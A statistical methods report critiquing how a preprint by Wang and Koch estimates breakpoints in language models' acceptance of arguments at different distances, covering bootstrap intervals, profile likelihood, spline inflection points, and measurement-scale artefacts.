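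The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable here because the estimated location depends on the few observations closest to the jump. Resampling with replacement leaves out each of these about 37% of the time and repeats others, but it never puts an observation at a new position, as repeating the study or using the smoothed bootstrap would. Seijo and Sen do not have a complete proof that the ordinary method fails, but their simulation gives strong evidence that it does. A bootstrap estimate contains the error of the original estimate plus a second error from resampling, so if the method worked, the bootstrap estimate's variance around the true location would be twice that of the original estimate. In their simulation it was more than eight times as large. Hidalgo and colleagues cite Yu (2014) for another failure of the bootstrap with jump locations.

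These results assume a continuous input. With six fixed levels, the data can show that a jump lies between levels 3 and 4 but not where, so the software picks a location by convention. Seijo and Sen take the lowest of the equally good locations, while Hidalgo and colleagues mention that researchers commonly take the highest. If the jump is large, nearly every bootstrap draw gives the same location, so the interval could run from 3.00 to 3.00 or from 4.00 to 4.00, depending on the convention. Neither is a meaningful measure of precision. The analyst should report that the jump lies between levels 3 and 4.

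If the true response is a straight line, there is no breakpoint for the interval to cover. The interval can still look convincing, because the bootstrap draws from the observed data, including any bend that arose by chance. If the estimated change of slope is twice its standard error, which is roughly borderline significant for a breakpoint fixed in advance, it would keep the same direction in about 98% of draws. Wang and Koch's high convergence counts are therefore not separate evidence that a breakpoint exists.

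### Two lines fitted to another shape

Real responses are unlikely to consist of two perfectly straight lines. Fong, Di and colleagues (2017), in *Model-robust inference for continuous threshold regression models*, developed intervals for joined lines that should have the right coverage even when the assumed model is wrong. But in that case the breakpoint is only the place where the two best-fitting lines would meet with unlimited data, and it may be far from any abrupt change.

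The estimated breakpoint can be far from a jump in the data. In the jump example from the first section's table of shapes, the outcome is 0 at levels 1 to 3 and 1 at levels 4 to 6. With equally many trials at each level, two joined lines fit best, and equally well, with the breakpoint anywhere from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 6. A breakpoint at 3.5, in the middle of the jump, fits no better than a single straight line. The gentle S-curve in the same table gives the same result. In noisy data from either shape, the bootstrap estimates would switch between the two ends of the range. The percentile interval would probably include 3.5, but only because it spans a region where very few of the estimates fall.

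Unequal trial counts break the tie between breakpoints that would otherwise fit equally well. Suppose Sonnet's outcomes had been exactly 1 at distances 1 to 3 and exactly 0 at distances 4 to 6, with the trial counts it actually had. The best-fitting lines would then meet at 4.57, even though the drop is between 3 and 4. Testing more dilemmas in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 4.57. A narrow interval therefore shows that the fitted breakpoint is stable, but does not show whether two lines are a suitable description of the data.

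### Distant breakpoints that fit almost equally well

Qwen-2.5's interval covers three quarters of the range because, as described earlier, its squared error is almost equally low for breakpoints around 4.51 and from 1 to 2. The error is only slightly higher from 5 to 6. Between the best and worst of these three regions, it differs by only 0.07, while the scatter of individual trials within cells is about 29.5 in the same units.

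A very small difference in the data can change which breakpoint fits best. Qwen-2.5's mean at distance 1 is 0.434, from 17 trials. If it were 0.446, a breakpoint between 1 and 2 would fit better than one near 4.5. The standard error of the mean is about 0.08, so random variation between draws is easily large enough to move the estimate by three steps.

The published interval, from 1.24 to 4.97, doesn't show that the bootstrap breakpoints fall into separate clumps. It includes 3, where two joined lines fit hardly better than one straight line. The middle of the interval is one of the least likely locations for the breakpoint, though a reader might assume it is the most likely. Every study that reports such an interval should include a histogram of the bootstrap breakpoints, which would show the clumps. With six levels, a short table giving the share of bootstrap breakpoints between each pair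 of adjacent levels would work as well.

For Phi-4, the histogram would show how much depends on the seven trials at distance 1. In the best fit, the lower line passes exactly through the means at distances 1 and 2. If $m$ is the mean at distance 1 and the other means stay as they are, the two lines cross at

$$\psi = 2 + \frac{0.070}{m - 0.234}$$

A mean of 0.35 instead of about 0.47 would move the breakpoint from 2.29 to 2.60. If the mean is below about 0.30, the crossing point is above 3, outside the gap between distances 2 and 3. With Phi-4's average scatter, the mean of seven trials has a standard error of about 0.07. The standard error would be larger if Phi-4's outcomes vary more at short distances, as Sonnet's do. In some bootstrap draws, the steep first segment therefore disappears and the fitted breakpoint falls elsewhere. This probably explains why the interval reaches 4.70, more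 than two steps above the estimate.

A histogram would also show any estimates piled up on the tested levels, which happens when the fitted lines cross outside the gap between the two sets of levels they were fitted to. The upper end of DeepSeek's interval is exactly 4.00, which might be a coincidence or might mean that many draws put the breakpoint at level 4.

To avoid overreading wide intervals, evaluators can decide before collecting data that an interval touching the edge of the tested range does not show a threshold inside that range. With only six levels, the edge should include the whole gap between the two lowest levels and the whole gap between the two highest, because the data cannot locate a breakpoint within either gap. Under this rule, the intervals for Qwen-2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max do not support an interior threshold. Phi-4's interval passes by 0.03 and GPT-5.4's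 by 0.06.

### A break in METR's time-horizon trend

Bootstrap distributions can be very lopsided. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of the tasks it can complete. In 2025 METR noticed that the trend in time horizon was steeper for models released from 2024 onwards. A contributor to an online forum then fitted two joined lines to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, using only the leading models, and found a break around February or March 2024.

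A reader experienced with the method objected that such breakpoints are unstable and predicted that this one would vary by several months. The contributor had already been refitting the lines with a random 20% of the models left out, and began recording the breakpoint from each refit. In decimal years, the 5th percentile was 2023.00, the median 2024.31 and the 95th percentile 2024.36. Half of the estimates fell within a span of two and a half months, but the 5th percentile was almost 16 months before the median. The 95th was 18 days after it.

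Unlike a bootstrap, repeatedly leaving out 20% of the data gives estimates that vary less than they would between independent samples, because any two of the resulting datasets share most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the spread is about half of what it should be, so the analyst has to double it.

The long tail is harder to deal with because its effect on the interval depends on the method. In the percentile method, it is a sign that the true break may have come earlier. If we use the basic bootstrap, another standard method, the tail is instead a sign that the estimate tends to come out too early, so the interval extends towards later dates. Here that would move the upper end from May 2024 into 2025.

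The choice of interval affects which explanations of the break are plausible. The contributor was considering whether models that reason step by step before answering had caused it. The first of these, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The percentile interval ends before that date, and would still do so if its upper end were twice as far from the median, but the basic interval includes the date. When two reasonable methods disagree this much, it is safest to show the bootstrap distribution and leave the cause open.

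### Draws without a breakpoint

For Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini, the fitting routine failed on roughly 70% of draws. The published intervals for these models use only the remaining draws, the samples of dilemmas in which the routine happened to find a bend. GPT-5.4-mini has 264 such draws, so the lower end of its interval is roughly the seventh-lowest estimate. The most informative result for this model is its 74% failure rate, and excluding the failed draws from the interval makes its breakpoint look better established than it is.

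GPT-4o's 25 failed draws could affect its interval, because a 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the draws at each end, which is 25 out of 1,000. If the failed draws all belonged below 2, the lower end of a complete interval would be the lowest estimate that the routine found, not 2.22. Phi-4 had 72 failed draws, nearly three times the number cut off at each end. Sonnet's single failed draw makes no difference.

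The bootstrap draws on which the fit fails are unlikely to be random. An iterative routine tends to fail when the two lines are nearly parallel or the bend lies in an outermost gap between data points, so leaving out the failed draws removes the samples that give evidence against an interior breakpoint.

A complete search avoids the problem and gives every draw a result, even if that result is "anywhere from 1 to 2", so the analyst can report how often each outcome occurred. A draw with nearly parallel lines will also return a breakpoint, so the change of slope is worth recording alongside the location. With six levels, the seven candidate fits described earlier are enough. For inputs with many levels, *chngpt*, a paper on software for threshold regression, describes a search over up to 500 candidate breakpoints.

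### Intervals from the likelihood

An analyst can also build an interval without resampling, by asking which breakpoints fit nearly as well as the best one. For each candidate $\psi$, the likelihood-ratio statistic compares the total squared error $S$, including the scatter of individual trials, with its value at the best breakpoint $\hat\psi$:

$$\mathrm{LR}(\psi) = n \ln \frac{S(\psi)}{S(\hat\psi)}$$

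The 95% profile-likelihood interval contains every $\psi$ for which this is at most 3.84. The table shows the result for four models.

| Model | Bootstrap (published) | Profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.42 to 4.44 | 3.24 to 4.98 |
| Phi-4 | 2.03 to 4.70 | 1 to about 3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 to 4.97 | the whole range |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.22 to 5.35 | the whole range |

When the evidence for a bend is so weak that a single straight line is within 3.84 of the best fit, this method usefully gives an interval that covers the whole range. Two joined lines never fit worse than a straight line, wherever they meet, so every possible breakpoint is also within 3.84 of the best fit. This happens for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

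For Phi-4, the two intervals differ at both ends. A breakpoint anywhere from 1 to 2 has an LR of only 2.6, so the profile interval reaches the lower edge of the range. The bootstrap interval stops just above 2, perhaps because the draws with a breakpoint below 2 were among the 72 that failed. The profile interval excludes everything above about 3.1 because the observed trials at distance 1 are strong evidence for an early bend. The bootstrap interval extends higher because it accounts for the possibility that seven other dilemmas would have given a different mean. These differences are a further reason not to call this breakpoint tightly identified.

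Sonnet's profile interval is about 70% wider than its bootstrap interval. Like ΔAIC, the profile calculation assumes independent trials with equal scatter at every distance, so it overstates the uncertainty of Sonnet's flat stretch. The bootstrap makes neither assumption.

A profile interval can also consist of separate pieces, unlike a percentile interval, which is always unbroken. At the 99% level, where the cut-off is 6.63, Sonnet's interval includes breakpoints from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 6 but not 2.5.

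The cut-off of 3.84 is itself an approximation for large samples. Hidalgo and colleagues replace it with a simulated one, in a procedure called the grid bootstrap:

1. Choose a candidate breakpoint, fit the lines with the break fixed there, and calculate LR.
2. Generate artificial datasets in which this candidate is the true breakpoint, by adding randomly altered residuals to the fitted lines.
3. Calculate LR in each artificial dataset and find the 95th percentile.
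4. Keep the candidate if its real LR is no higher than that percentile, then move on to the next candidate.

Their version of the statistic allows for a gap between the lines, and the resulting interval is valid for a kink as well as for a jump. They recommend it for studies of how government debt affects economic growth, where theory gives little guidance on whether to expect a kink or a jump, as is also true in most model evaluations. However, their proof assumes that the input varies continuously, so for an evaluation with six levels the analyst would have to check the interval's coverage by simulation. To account for clustering by item, the analyst could reverse the signs of all of an item's residuals together in step 2.

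### Comparing two models' breakpoints

Wang and Koch's claim that newer models accept views from further away depends on differences between breakpoints. The published intervals all overlap, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two independent estimates are 1.0 apart and each has a margin of error of 0.6. Their intervals overlap, but the margin of error for the difference is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$, so the difference is significant.

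The published intervals allow a rough calculation of the same kind. Because they are lopsided, it has to use the appropriate arm of each one. If model A has breakpoint $\psi_A$ and interval $l_A$ to $u_A$, and likewise for B, the lower end for the difference is

$$(\psi_A - \psi_B) - \sqrt{(\psi_A - l_A)^2 + (u_B - \psi_B)^2}$$

The upper end adds the square root of the sum of the other two squared arms. The table compares GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the two newer models that have a positive ΔAIC.

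| Newer model minus older model | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 minus DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.02 | −0.40 to 1.66 |
| GPT-5.4 minus GPT-4o | 0.89 | −0.63 to 2.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 minus DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.57 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 minus GPT-4o | 0.44 | −0.54 to 1.90 |

All four differences are positive, as Wang and Koch expect, but all four intervals include both zero and differences of more than a full step.

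The approximation treats the two models' estimates as independent, although both models responded to largely the same dilemmas. A better method is to bootstrap the difference itself. Each draw takes 78 dilemmas from the full set, uses the same ones for both models, fits each model separately and records one breakpoint minus the other. If a dilemma tends to push both breakpoints in the same direction, much of its effect cancels, and the interval for the difference becomes narrower. The published tables don't contain enough information to calculate how much narrower, but Wang and Koch could run this analysis on their existing trials without new model calls.

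The apparent gap between generations depends heavily on how one classifies Phi-4, whose own breakpoint rests on seven trials. In the first experiment, Wang and Koch place it with the "older or smaller" models. With that grouping, the average breakpoint is 1.16 steps higher for the newer models, with an approximate interval from just above zero to 1.7. If Phi-4 counts as a newer model, as it does in the second experiment, the difference shrinks to 0.06. Even a precise estimate for these five models would be weak evidence about newer models in general, because each group contains only two or three.

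## Checking a breakpoint against a cubic spline

Wang and Koch also check their breakpoints with a method that doesn't assume straight lines. They fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, to each model's trials and check whether the curve's inflection point falls inside the bootstrap interval for the breakpoint. It does for four of the seven models they compare. But an inflection point and a breakpoint are different features of a curve, so whether they match isn't good evidence for or against a threshold. Unless described as published, figures for their models are this report's calculations from the preprint's rounded tables.

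### Knots, degrees of freedom and curvature

A spline was originally a thin strip of wood or metal that craftsmen bent around weights to draw smooth curves, as Perperoglou, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2019), in *A review of spline function procedures in R*, explain. A statistical spline joins short polynomial pieces end to end, and the joins are its knots. In a cubic spline the pieces have degree three, and neighbouring pieces share the same height, slope and second derivative at the knot. With one knot at $\tau$, the formula adds one term to an ordinary cubic polynomial $p(x)$, which has four coefficients:

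$$f(x) = p(x) + c\,\max(0,\; x-\tau)^3$$

The last term resembles the one that produces a kink, but cubing it makes the change after the knot gradual. The analyst usually chooses the knots in advance, so least squares can find all the coefficients in one step.

A spline's degrees of freedom are the number of coefficients estimated from the data. An ordinary cubic spline with $K$ knots has $K+4$. A natural cubic spline has to be straight at both ends, which stops it from swinging at the edges of the data. It has one degree of freedom per knot, counting a knot at each end. A spline with too many knots follows noise, and one with too few is too rigid. When Perperoglou and colleagues ran several R packages on the same simple data, the results differed, mostly because of settings like these.

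The second derivative of a curve measures how its slope is changing. It is positive where the curve bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards, and it changes sign at an inflection point. The second derivative of a cubic spline consists of straight segments that meet at the knots, so an inflection point is where one of those segments crosses zero.

### Inflection against breakpoint

Two lines that meet at a kink have curvature only at the breakpoint, where the slope changes abruptly. A smooth curve that approximates the kink should therefore have its largest second derivative near the breakpoint, whereas the second derivative at an inflection point is zero.

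The inflection point is a better match for a jump. Chaudhuri and Marron (2002) note in *Curvature vs. Slope Inference for Features in Nonparametric Curve Estimates* that the slope of a smoothed curve peaks at a jump, so its second derivative crosses zero there.

A curve with no breakpoint shows how far apart the two estimates can be. This one falls smoothly from about 0.5 to 0 and is steepest at distance 3:

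$$f(d) = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{2(d-3)}}$$

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 0.491 | 0.440 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Best two lines | 0.533 | 0.384 | 0.236 | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

With the same number of trials at each distance, the two best-fitting lines meet at 4.50, 1.5 steps beyond the inflection point. The first line is fitted to both the flat start of the curve and the drop, so it falls by only 0.148 per step, compared with 0.25 for the curve at its steepest. The line therefore reaches the bottom later than the curve does. The curve's second derivative peaks at $3 + \ln(2+\sqrt{3})/2$, or about 3.66, so the breakpoint doesn't mark the greatest curvature either.

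The two lines still remove about 70% of the squared error that a single straight line leaves, so with enough trials ΔAIC would strongly favour a breakpoint.

Medical papers often call a breakpoint an "inflection point", which may confuse readers who know these methods from medicine. *Nonlinear relationship between HbA1c and coronary artery calcium score progression* uses the term for the point where two fitted lines meet, at an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 5.8. *Association between needle track bleeding and postoperative immediate pneumothorax* uses the term both for a feature of a spline and for a breakpoint at 8 mm from a piecewise fit.

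The label can also make a weak result look established. *Elevated platelet-to-lymphocyte ratio is associated with stroke-associated pneumonia in acute ischemic stroke* reports an "inflection point" to three decimal places, although its two-piece model did not fit significantly better than a straight line (p = 0.17). *Elevated C-reactive protein-to-albumin ratio is associated with early neurological deterioration* reports a similar result (p = 0.09) more carefully, calling the location a "candidate inflection point" and concluding that the analysis does not establish a threshold.

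### The published comparison

The table gives the published results, with the narrowest breakpoint interval first. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between trials that the spline explains.

| Model | $R^2$ | Inflection point | Breakpoint interval | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.10 | 2.66 | 3.02 to 4.00 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.21 | 2.90 | 3.42 to 4.44 | no |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 2.96 | 3.20 to 4.94 | no |
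| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 2.85 | 2.22 to 4.37 | yes |
| Phi-4 | 0.17 | 3.19 | 2.03 to 4.70 | yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 0.12 | 3.21 | 2.02 to 5.10 | yes |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.06 | 4.07 | 1.24 to 4.97 | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.09 | 3.18 | "not identified" | – |

The three models that fail have the three narrowest intervals. A wide interval is more likely to contain the inflection point, so models with imprecise breakpoints pass more easily. All eight inflection points lie between 2.66 and 4.07, and the intervals of the four models that pass each contain that whole range, so these models would have passed with any other model's inflection point.

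The preprint leaves GPT-5.4-mini out of the comparison because its breakpoint is not identified, but counts Qwen-2.5 as a pass even though it describes that model's breakpoint as not identified too. GPT-5.4-mini's interval, from 1.22 to 5.35, would also have contained its inflection point.

Wang and Koch interpret the three mismatches, along with the borderline case of GPT-4o, as evidence of a "soft-turn/hard-floor" pattern rather than as failures. They place the turn near distance 3 and the floor near distance 4. But the inflection point of a falling S-curve is where it falls fastest, and half of the fall is already over by then. Sonnet's mean drops from 0.389 to 0.106 between distances 2 and 3, so most of its decline comes before the soft turn supposedly begins.

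A single smooth decline, with no separate phases, explains the gap between the two estimates. With Sonnet's trial counts, the best breakpoint for the smooth curve above is 4.37, while its inflection point is still 3. Sonnet's published breakpoint is 4.08, and its published inflection point is 2.90.

### Refitting the spline

In their preprint, Wang and Koch describe their spline only as cubic with five degrees of freedom. A natural cubic spline with knots at 1, 2.25, 3.5, 4.75 and 6, fitted to the cell means, reproduces all eight published inflection points to within 0.03. For five models, some cell means are not printed and were inferred from the published averages, as in earlier sections. Wang and Koch probably used this spline or one very close to it.

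| Model | Published | Refitted | Shape of the curve at that point | Another inflection at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.85 | 2.87 | steepest fall | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.66 | 2.63 | steepest rise | 4.36 |
| Phi-4 | 3.19 | 3.20 | flattest part of a pause | 4.36 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 4.07 | 4.07 | steepest fall after a pause | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.96 | 2.98 | steepest fall | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.18 | 3.19 | steepest fall | none |
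| Qwen-3.7-Max | 3.21 | 3.21 | steepest fall | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.90 | 2.91 | steepest fall | 4.45 |

Five of the curves have two inflection points, although the preprint reports one for each model. The reported points also mark different features of the curves. DeepSeek's is where its acceptance rises fastest before a peak, so it cannot be a soft turn towards rejection. Phi-4's is where the curve is flattest during a pause in its decline, because the means at distances 3 and 4 are both 0.087.

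That pause may be noise, because the downward curvature that creates Phi-4's inflection point is only about 0.9 standard errors from zero. Without that curvature, the curve would bend upwards throughout.

Noise easily affects the spline's curvature because the spline has five coefficients for only six levels. With six coefficients, it could pass through all six cell means exactly. For Sonnet, the straight line explains 14% of the variation between trials, the two joined lines explain 16% and the spline explains 21%. No function of distance could explain more than about 22%, because the rest is variation between trials at the same distance. The spline therefore passes close to the cell means and fits their random errors too.

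Sonnet's inflection point is less sensitive to noise than Phi-4's, with a sampling error of roughly 0.1 either way. The choice of knots affects it more than noise does. An ordinary cubic spline with one knot, which also has five degrees of freedom, puts Sonnet's inflection point at 2.95 when the knot is at distance 4 and at 2.60 when the knot is at distance 3.

The spline also puts the inflection point in nearly the same place for a kink as for a smooth decline. Suppose the outcomes at distances 1 to 6 are exactly 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0, 0 and 0. They form a perfect kink at distance 4, with no inflection point. With equal trial counts, the five-knot spline still has an inflection point at 2.64. It cannot bend sharply enough at distance 4, so it spreads the upward bend over neighbouring distances and bends slightly downward earlier to compensate. For the smooth curve, whose true inflection point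 is at 3, the same spline has an inflection point at 2.94.

This check would therefore place the inflection point more than a step below the breakpoint whether the two-line model were exactly right or the response were a smooth S-curve. So neither the three published mismatches nor the four matches provide evidence for or against the breakpoints.

### Ways to test for a bend

To check for a kink with a smooth curve, an analyst should look for the point of greatest curvature, not an inflection point. A cubic spline with few knots is poorly suited to this because its second derivative is made of straight segments, so the largest value always falls on a knot. For Sonnet, the refitted spline bends upward most strongly at 3.5, but the strongest bend could only have been at one of the three inner knots. Perperoglou and colleagues note that a higher-degree polynomial is sometimes appropriate when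 the analyst is interested in derivatives. With six levels, though, there is little room for a more flexible curve.

A simpler measure works directly on the cell means. At each inner level $x$, the second difference is

$$D_x = \bar y_{x-1} - 2\bar y_x + \bar y_{x+1}$$

The second difference of the means is zero where three neighbouring means lie on a straight line. A kink between two levels gives non-zero values of the same sign at those two levels only, and they add up to the change in slope. A jump gives two values of equal size and opposite sign. An S-curve also gives values that change sign, but more gradually.

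| Outcomes | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect kink at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Jump from 0.5 to 0 between 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Smooth curve from the example | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.48 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Sonnet's acceptance curve has by far its largest bend at distance 2, where it turns from rising to falling steeply. It has a smaller bend at distance 4, near the published breakpoint, but if that were the only kink, the bend at distances 2 and 3 would be zero.

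Second differences are noisy, so these values need margins of error. If all cell means are equally precise, the standard error of a second difference is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times that of one mean. An analyst who looks at four second differences also has four chances of a false alarm. Simultaneous intervals correct for this by being wide enough to contain all four true values at once in 95% of studies.

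With Sonnet's average scatter, the simultaneous margins are 0.26, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.21, so only the bend at distance 2 is clearly different from zero. After allowing for the smaller scatter at long distances, the bends at distances 2 and 4 are both borderline, at about 2.5 and 2.8 standard errors from zero.

Chaudhuri and Marron (1999), in *SiZer for exploration of structures in curves*, developed a more thorough method for inputs with many levels. SiZer, named for the "significant zero crossings" of derivatives, smooths the data by many different amounts and computes a confidence interval for the slope at every location each time. It then draws a map with the input along one axis and the amount of smoothing along the other, coloured to show where the curve is significantly rising, significantly falling, or neither. The analyst doesn't have to pick one amount of smoothing and can see whether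 a feature appears at many amounts or just one.

Chaudhuri and Marron's 2002 paper extends the map to the second derivative. One of its examples is a marathon in Raleigh, North Carolina, where officials were thought to have sent the leading runners on a shorter route by mistake. Among 1,056 half-marathon times, the fast group formed only a shoulder on the main peak of the distribution. The slope map showed a single peak, but the curvature map showed a significant upward bend at around 103 minutes. Chaudhuri and Marron concluded that the data contained two groups. They also found that, with little smoothing, random variation affects estimates of curvature more than estimates of slope, so a real bend may become significant only with more smoothing.

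Standard SiZer assumes independent observations, which would be wrong for trials that share a test item. Harezlak, Sarwat and colleagues (2020), in *PS-SiZer map to investigate significant features of body-weight profile changes*, adapted it for repeated measurements of the same patients. They gave each patient a separate baseline and used simultaneous confidence bands for the slope. With data from 185,010 people starting HIV treatment, they estimated how long patients kept gaining weight. In Southern Africa, the gain lasted 59.9 weeks on treatments that included stavudine and 133.8 weeks on other treatments.

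An evaluator could treat test items like these patients and look for the input level at which a model's response stops falling. The answer would depend partly on the size of the study, because a larger study can detect a small remaining slope at higher input levels. RDocumentation's *SiZer* (2022) describes an R package that includes the original maps and piecewise-linear fits, so an analyst can run both on the same data. But six levels are too few for a useful map, since even light smoothing would blend neighbouring levels.

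Some ecologists define a threshold directly from a smooth curve. *Extreme drought pushes stream invertebrate communities over functional thresholds* defines it as the region where the slope exceeds 1 after both variables are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This gives a range instead of a single point, which suits a gradual change. However, a rescaled curve that rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the other has an average slope of 1. Unless the curve is straight, its slope must exceed 1 somewhere, so every smooth S-curve has a threshold under this rule.

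Any location read off a smooth curve also needs its own interval. *Distinct Thresholds and Interactive Effects of Environmental Drivers*, a study of forest productivity, uses a clustered bootstrap that resamples whole measurement sites to get one. Wang and Koch could do the same for their inflection points by resampling dilemmas.

The spline and the two lines can also compete on how well they predict new data:

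1. Divide the test items into ten groups.
2. Leave out one group and fit both curves to the rest, repeating the search for the breakpoint.
3. Predict the trials in the omitted group and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat for the other nine groups and compare the totals.

The published tables don't allow this, but AIC gives a rough idea of the result. For Sonnet, the spline's AIC is about 15 points lower than that of the two lines, which is in turn 5.4 points lower than that of the single line. The spline's AIC is also about 4 points lower than that of the two lines for GPT-5.4, and roughly the same for DeepSeek and Phi-4. These figures assume independent trials with equal scatter.

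If the spline predicts the test trials better than the two-line model does, the two-line model doesn't capture the full pattern, but the response is not necessarily smooth. The test trials are at the same six levels as the training trials, so any curve that gets the six means right will predict the test trials well, whether it changes smoothly or abruptly between levels.

### When several methods agree

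Researchers sometimes run several methods and treat agreement between them as confirmation. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, did this to find the text length at which a model's reading comprehension collapses. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions about texts of different lengths. Accuracy, measured by a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.556 at 40% of the model's maximum context length to 0.302 at 50%.

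Five detectors put the threshold at 41.8%, 42.5%, 43.2%, 44.5% and 45.0% of the maximum. Wang and colleagues report the median, 43.2%, and present the small spread of 1.2 percentage points as validation.

Four of the five methods are variants of one procedure. They list local peaks in performance between 30% and 60% of the maximum length, discard peaks that are soon followed by a recovery, and favour those followed by a lasting decline. They then usually choose the peak with the largest drop after it. The fifth method averages performance within bins and picks the best bin between 35% and 55%. All five locate a high point before a decline, in nearly the same window, so they should produce similar estimates even if the decline is gradual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared filter may limit the diversity of the methods, but argue that the consistent results suggest robustness.

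Their rule for rating confidence is also generous. It gives a "high" rating if the standard deviation of the estimates is below 5 percentage points and "medium" if it is below 10. Estimates scattered at random between 30% and 60% have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so they would typically earn a "medium" rating.

The procedure also leaves out any detector that finds no threshold. All five found one in this study, but if three found none in another study and the other two agreed closely, the procedure would still report a threshold with high confidence. It records the share of detectors that succeeded but doesn't use it in the confidence rating. Like the failed bootstrap draws in Wang and Koch's intervals, a detector's failure to find a threshold is evidence that the data may not contain one.

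The researchers could use a simulation to check how strongly the detectors' agreement supports a collapse. They could generate artificial data that decline steadily, with realistic scatter, run all five detectors on them and count how often the detectors agree on a threshold. If the detectors often agree on the artificial data, their agreement on the real data is weak evidence of a collapse.

Wang and colleagues also report that theory supports their estimate. Qwen2.5-7B encodes each token's position with a rotation, and they argue that distant positions become hard to tell apart beyond a certain length. They compare a predicted threshold of 49% of the maximum length with the observed 43.2%. But their formula multiplies the period of the rotation, 62,832 tokens, by a factor of 0.4 to 0.5, which gives only 19% to 24%. The 49% is roughly the period without that factor.

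## Breakpoints created by the measurement scale or the design

The methods described so far take the outcome scale and the choice of trials as given. Either can produce a bend in the cell means even when the model's response to the input has no bend. In Wang and Koch's first experiment, the scale could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's response levels off near distance 4, and the choice of target positions could explain why it drops there. Figures for their models are this report's own calculations unless described as published.

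### Declines that run into a floor

A probability cannot go below zero, so if it keeps falling as the input rises, it has to level off. A single straight line cannot follow that curve, but two joined lines can, and they tend to meet near the point where the probability reaches zero.

Log-odds have no floor. For a probability $p$, they are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 at a probability of one half and falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Suppose that each extra step of distance divides the odds of adopting a position by four. On the log-odds scale this is a perfectly straight line.

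| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | −1.39 | −2.77 | −4.16 | −5.55 | −6.93 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Best two lines | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.011 | −0.008 |

If each distance has the same number of trials, the two best-fitting lines for the probabilities meet at 2.48. They remove 99% of the squared error left by a single line, so ΔAIC would strongly favour a breakpoint in any reasonably large study. But every step has the same effect on the odds, and the breakpoint appears only because the probability is approaching its limit.

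Sonnet's results can be converted in the same way. The published outcome is a change in probability, which the conversion treats as the final probability. The error is small for Sonnet because its own answer has an average probability of 0.98 before any argument, leaving 0.02 for the other six positions combined.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell mean (published) | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
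| Log-odds | −1.42 | −0.45 | −2.13 | −6.2 | – | – |

On the probability scale, Sonnet's decline slows down: it loses 0.283 between distances 2 and 3, 0.104 between 3 and 4, and almost nothing after that. On the log-odds scale, the decline speeds up, from a drop of 1.7 between distances 2 and 3 to 4.1 between 3 and 4. The value at distance 4 depends on a net gain of about three answers, but even if the true rate there were three times as high, the second log-odds drop would be 2.9, still larger than the first. The log-odds of the observed means are undefined at distances 5 and 6, so we cannot tell whether the decline continues on that scale.

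The flattening at 4.08 therefore comes from the probability scale. If the log-odds bend at all, they do so near distance 3, and the response becomes steeper beyond that point, not flatter. This is closer than their fitted lines to Wang and Koch's description of adoption falling sharply past a limit, though it would put the limit about one step lower.

Log-odds are not automatically the right scale. One reason to prefer them is that a language model computes a score for every possible token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. If an argument changes the score of one digit by a fixed amount, the log-odds of that digit change by the same amount. But Sonnet's cell means average over dilemmas on which its answers are mostly all or nothing, so their log-odds mainly describe the share of dilemmas on which it switches, not a score inside the model.

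### Bends that survive a change of scale

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a result expressed in response probabilities is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, such as memory strength, and that researchers must specify how that quantity maps onto the probabilities before drawing conclusions about it. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, restate the point that some interactions could appear even when two effects simply add up in the underlying quantity, because the relation between that quantity and its measure is curved.

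Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such interactions removable, because a change of scale can make them disappear. Interactions in which the lines cross are not removable. A kink raises the same issue, since it means that the effect of one more step depends on how many steps came before. Some features of a response curve survive any rescaling that is continuous and keeps the order of the values:

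- A reversal survives, because a curve that rises and then falls will do so on every such scale. DeepSeek-V3.2's peak near distance 4 is of this kind, and so is Sonnet's rise from distance 1 to distance 2, if it is not just noise.
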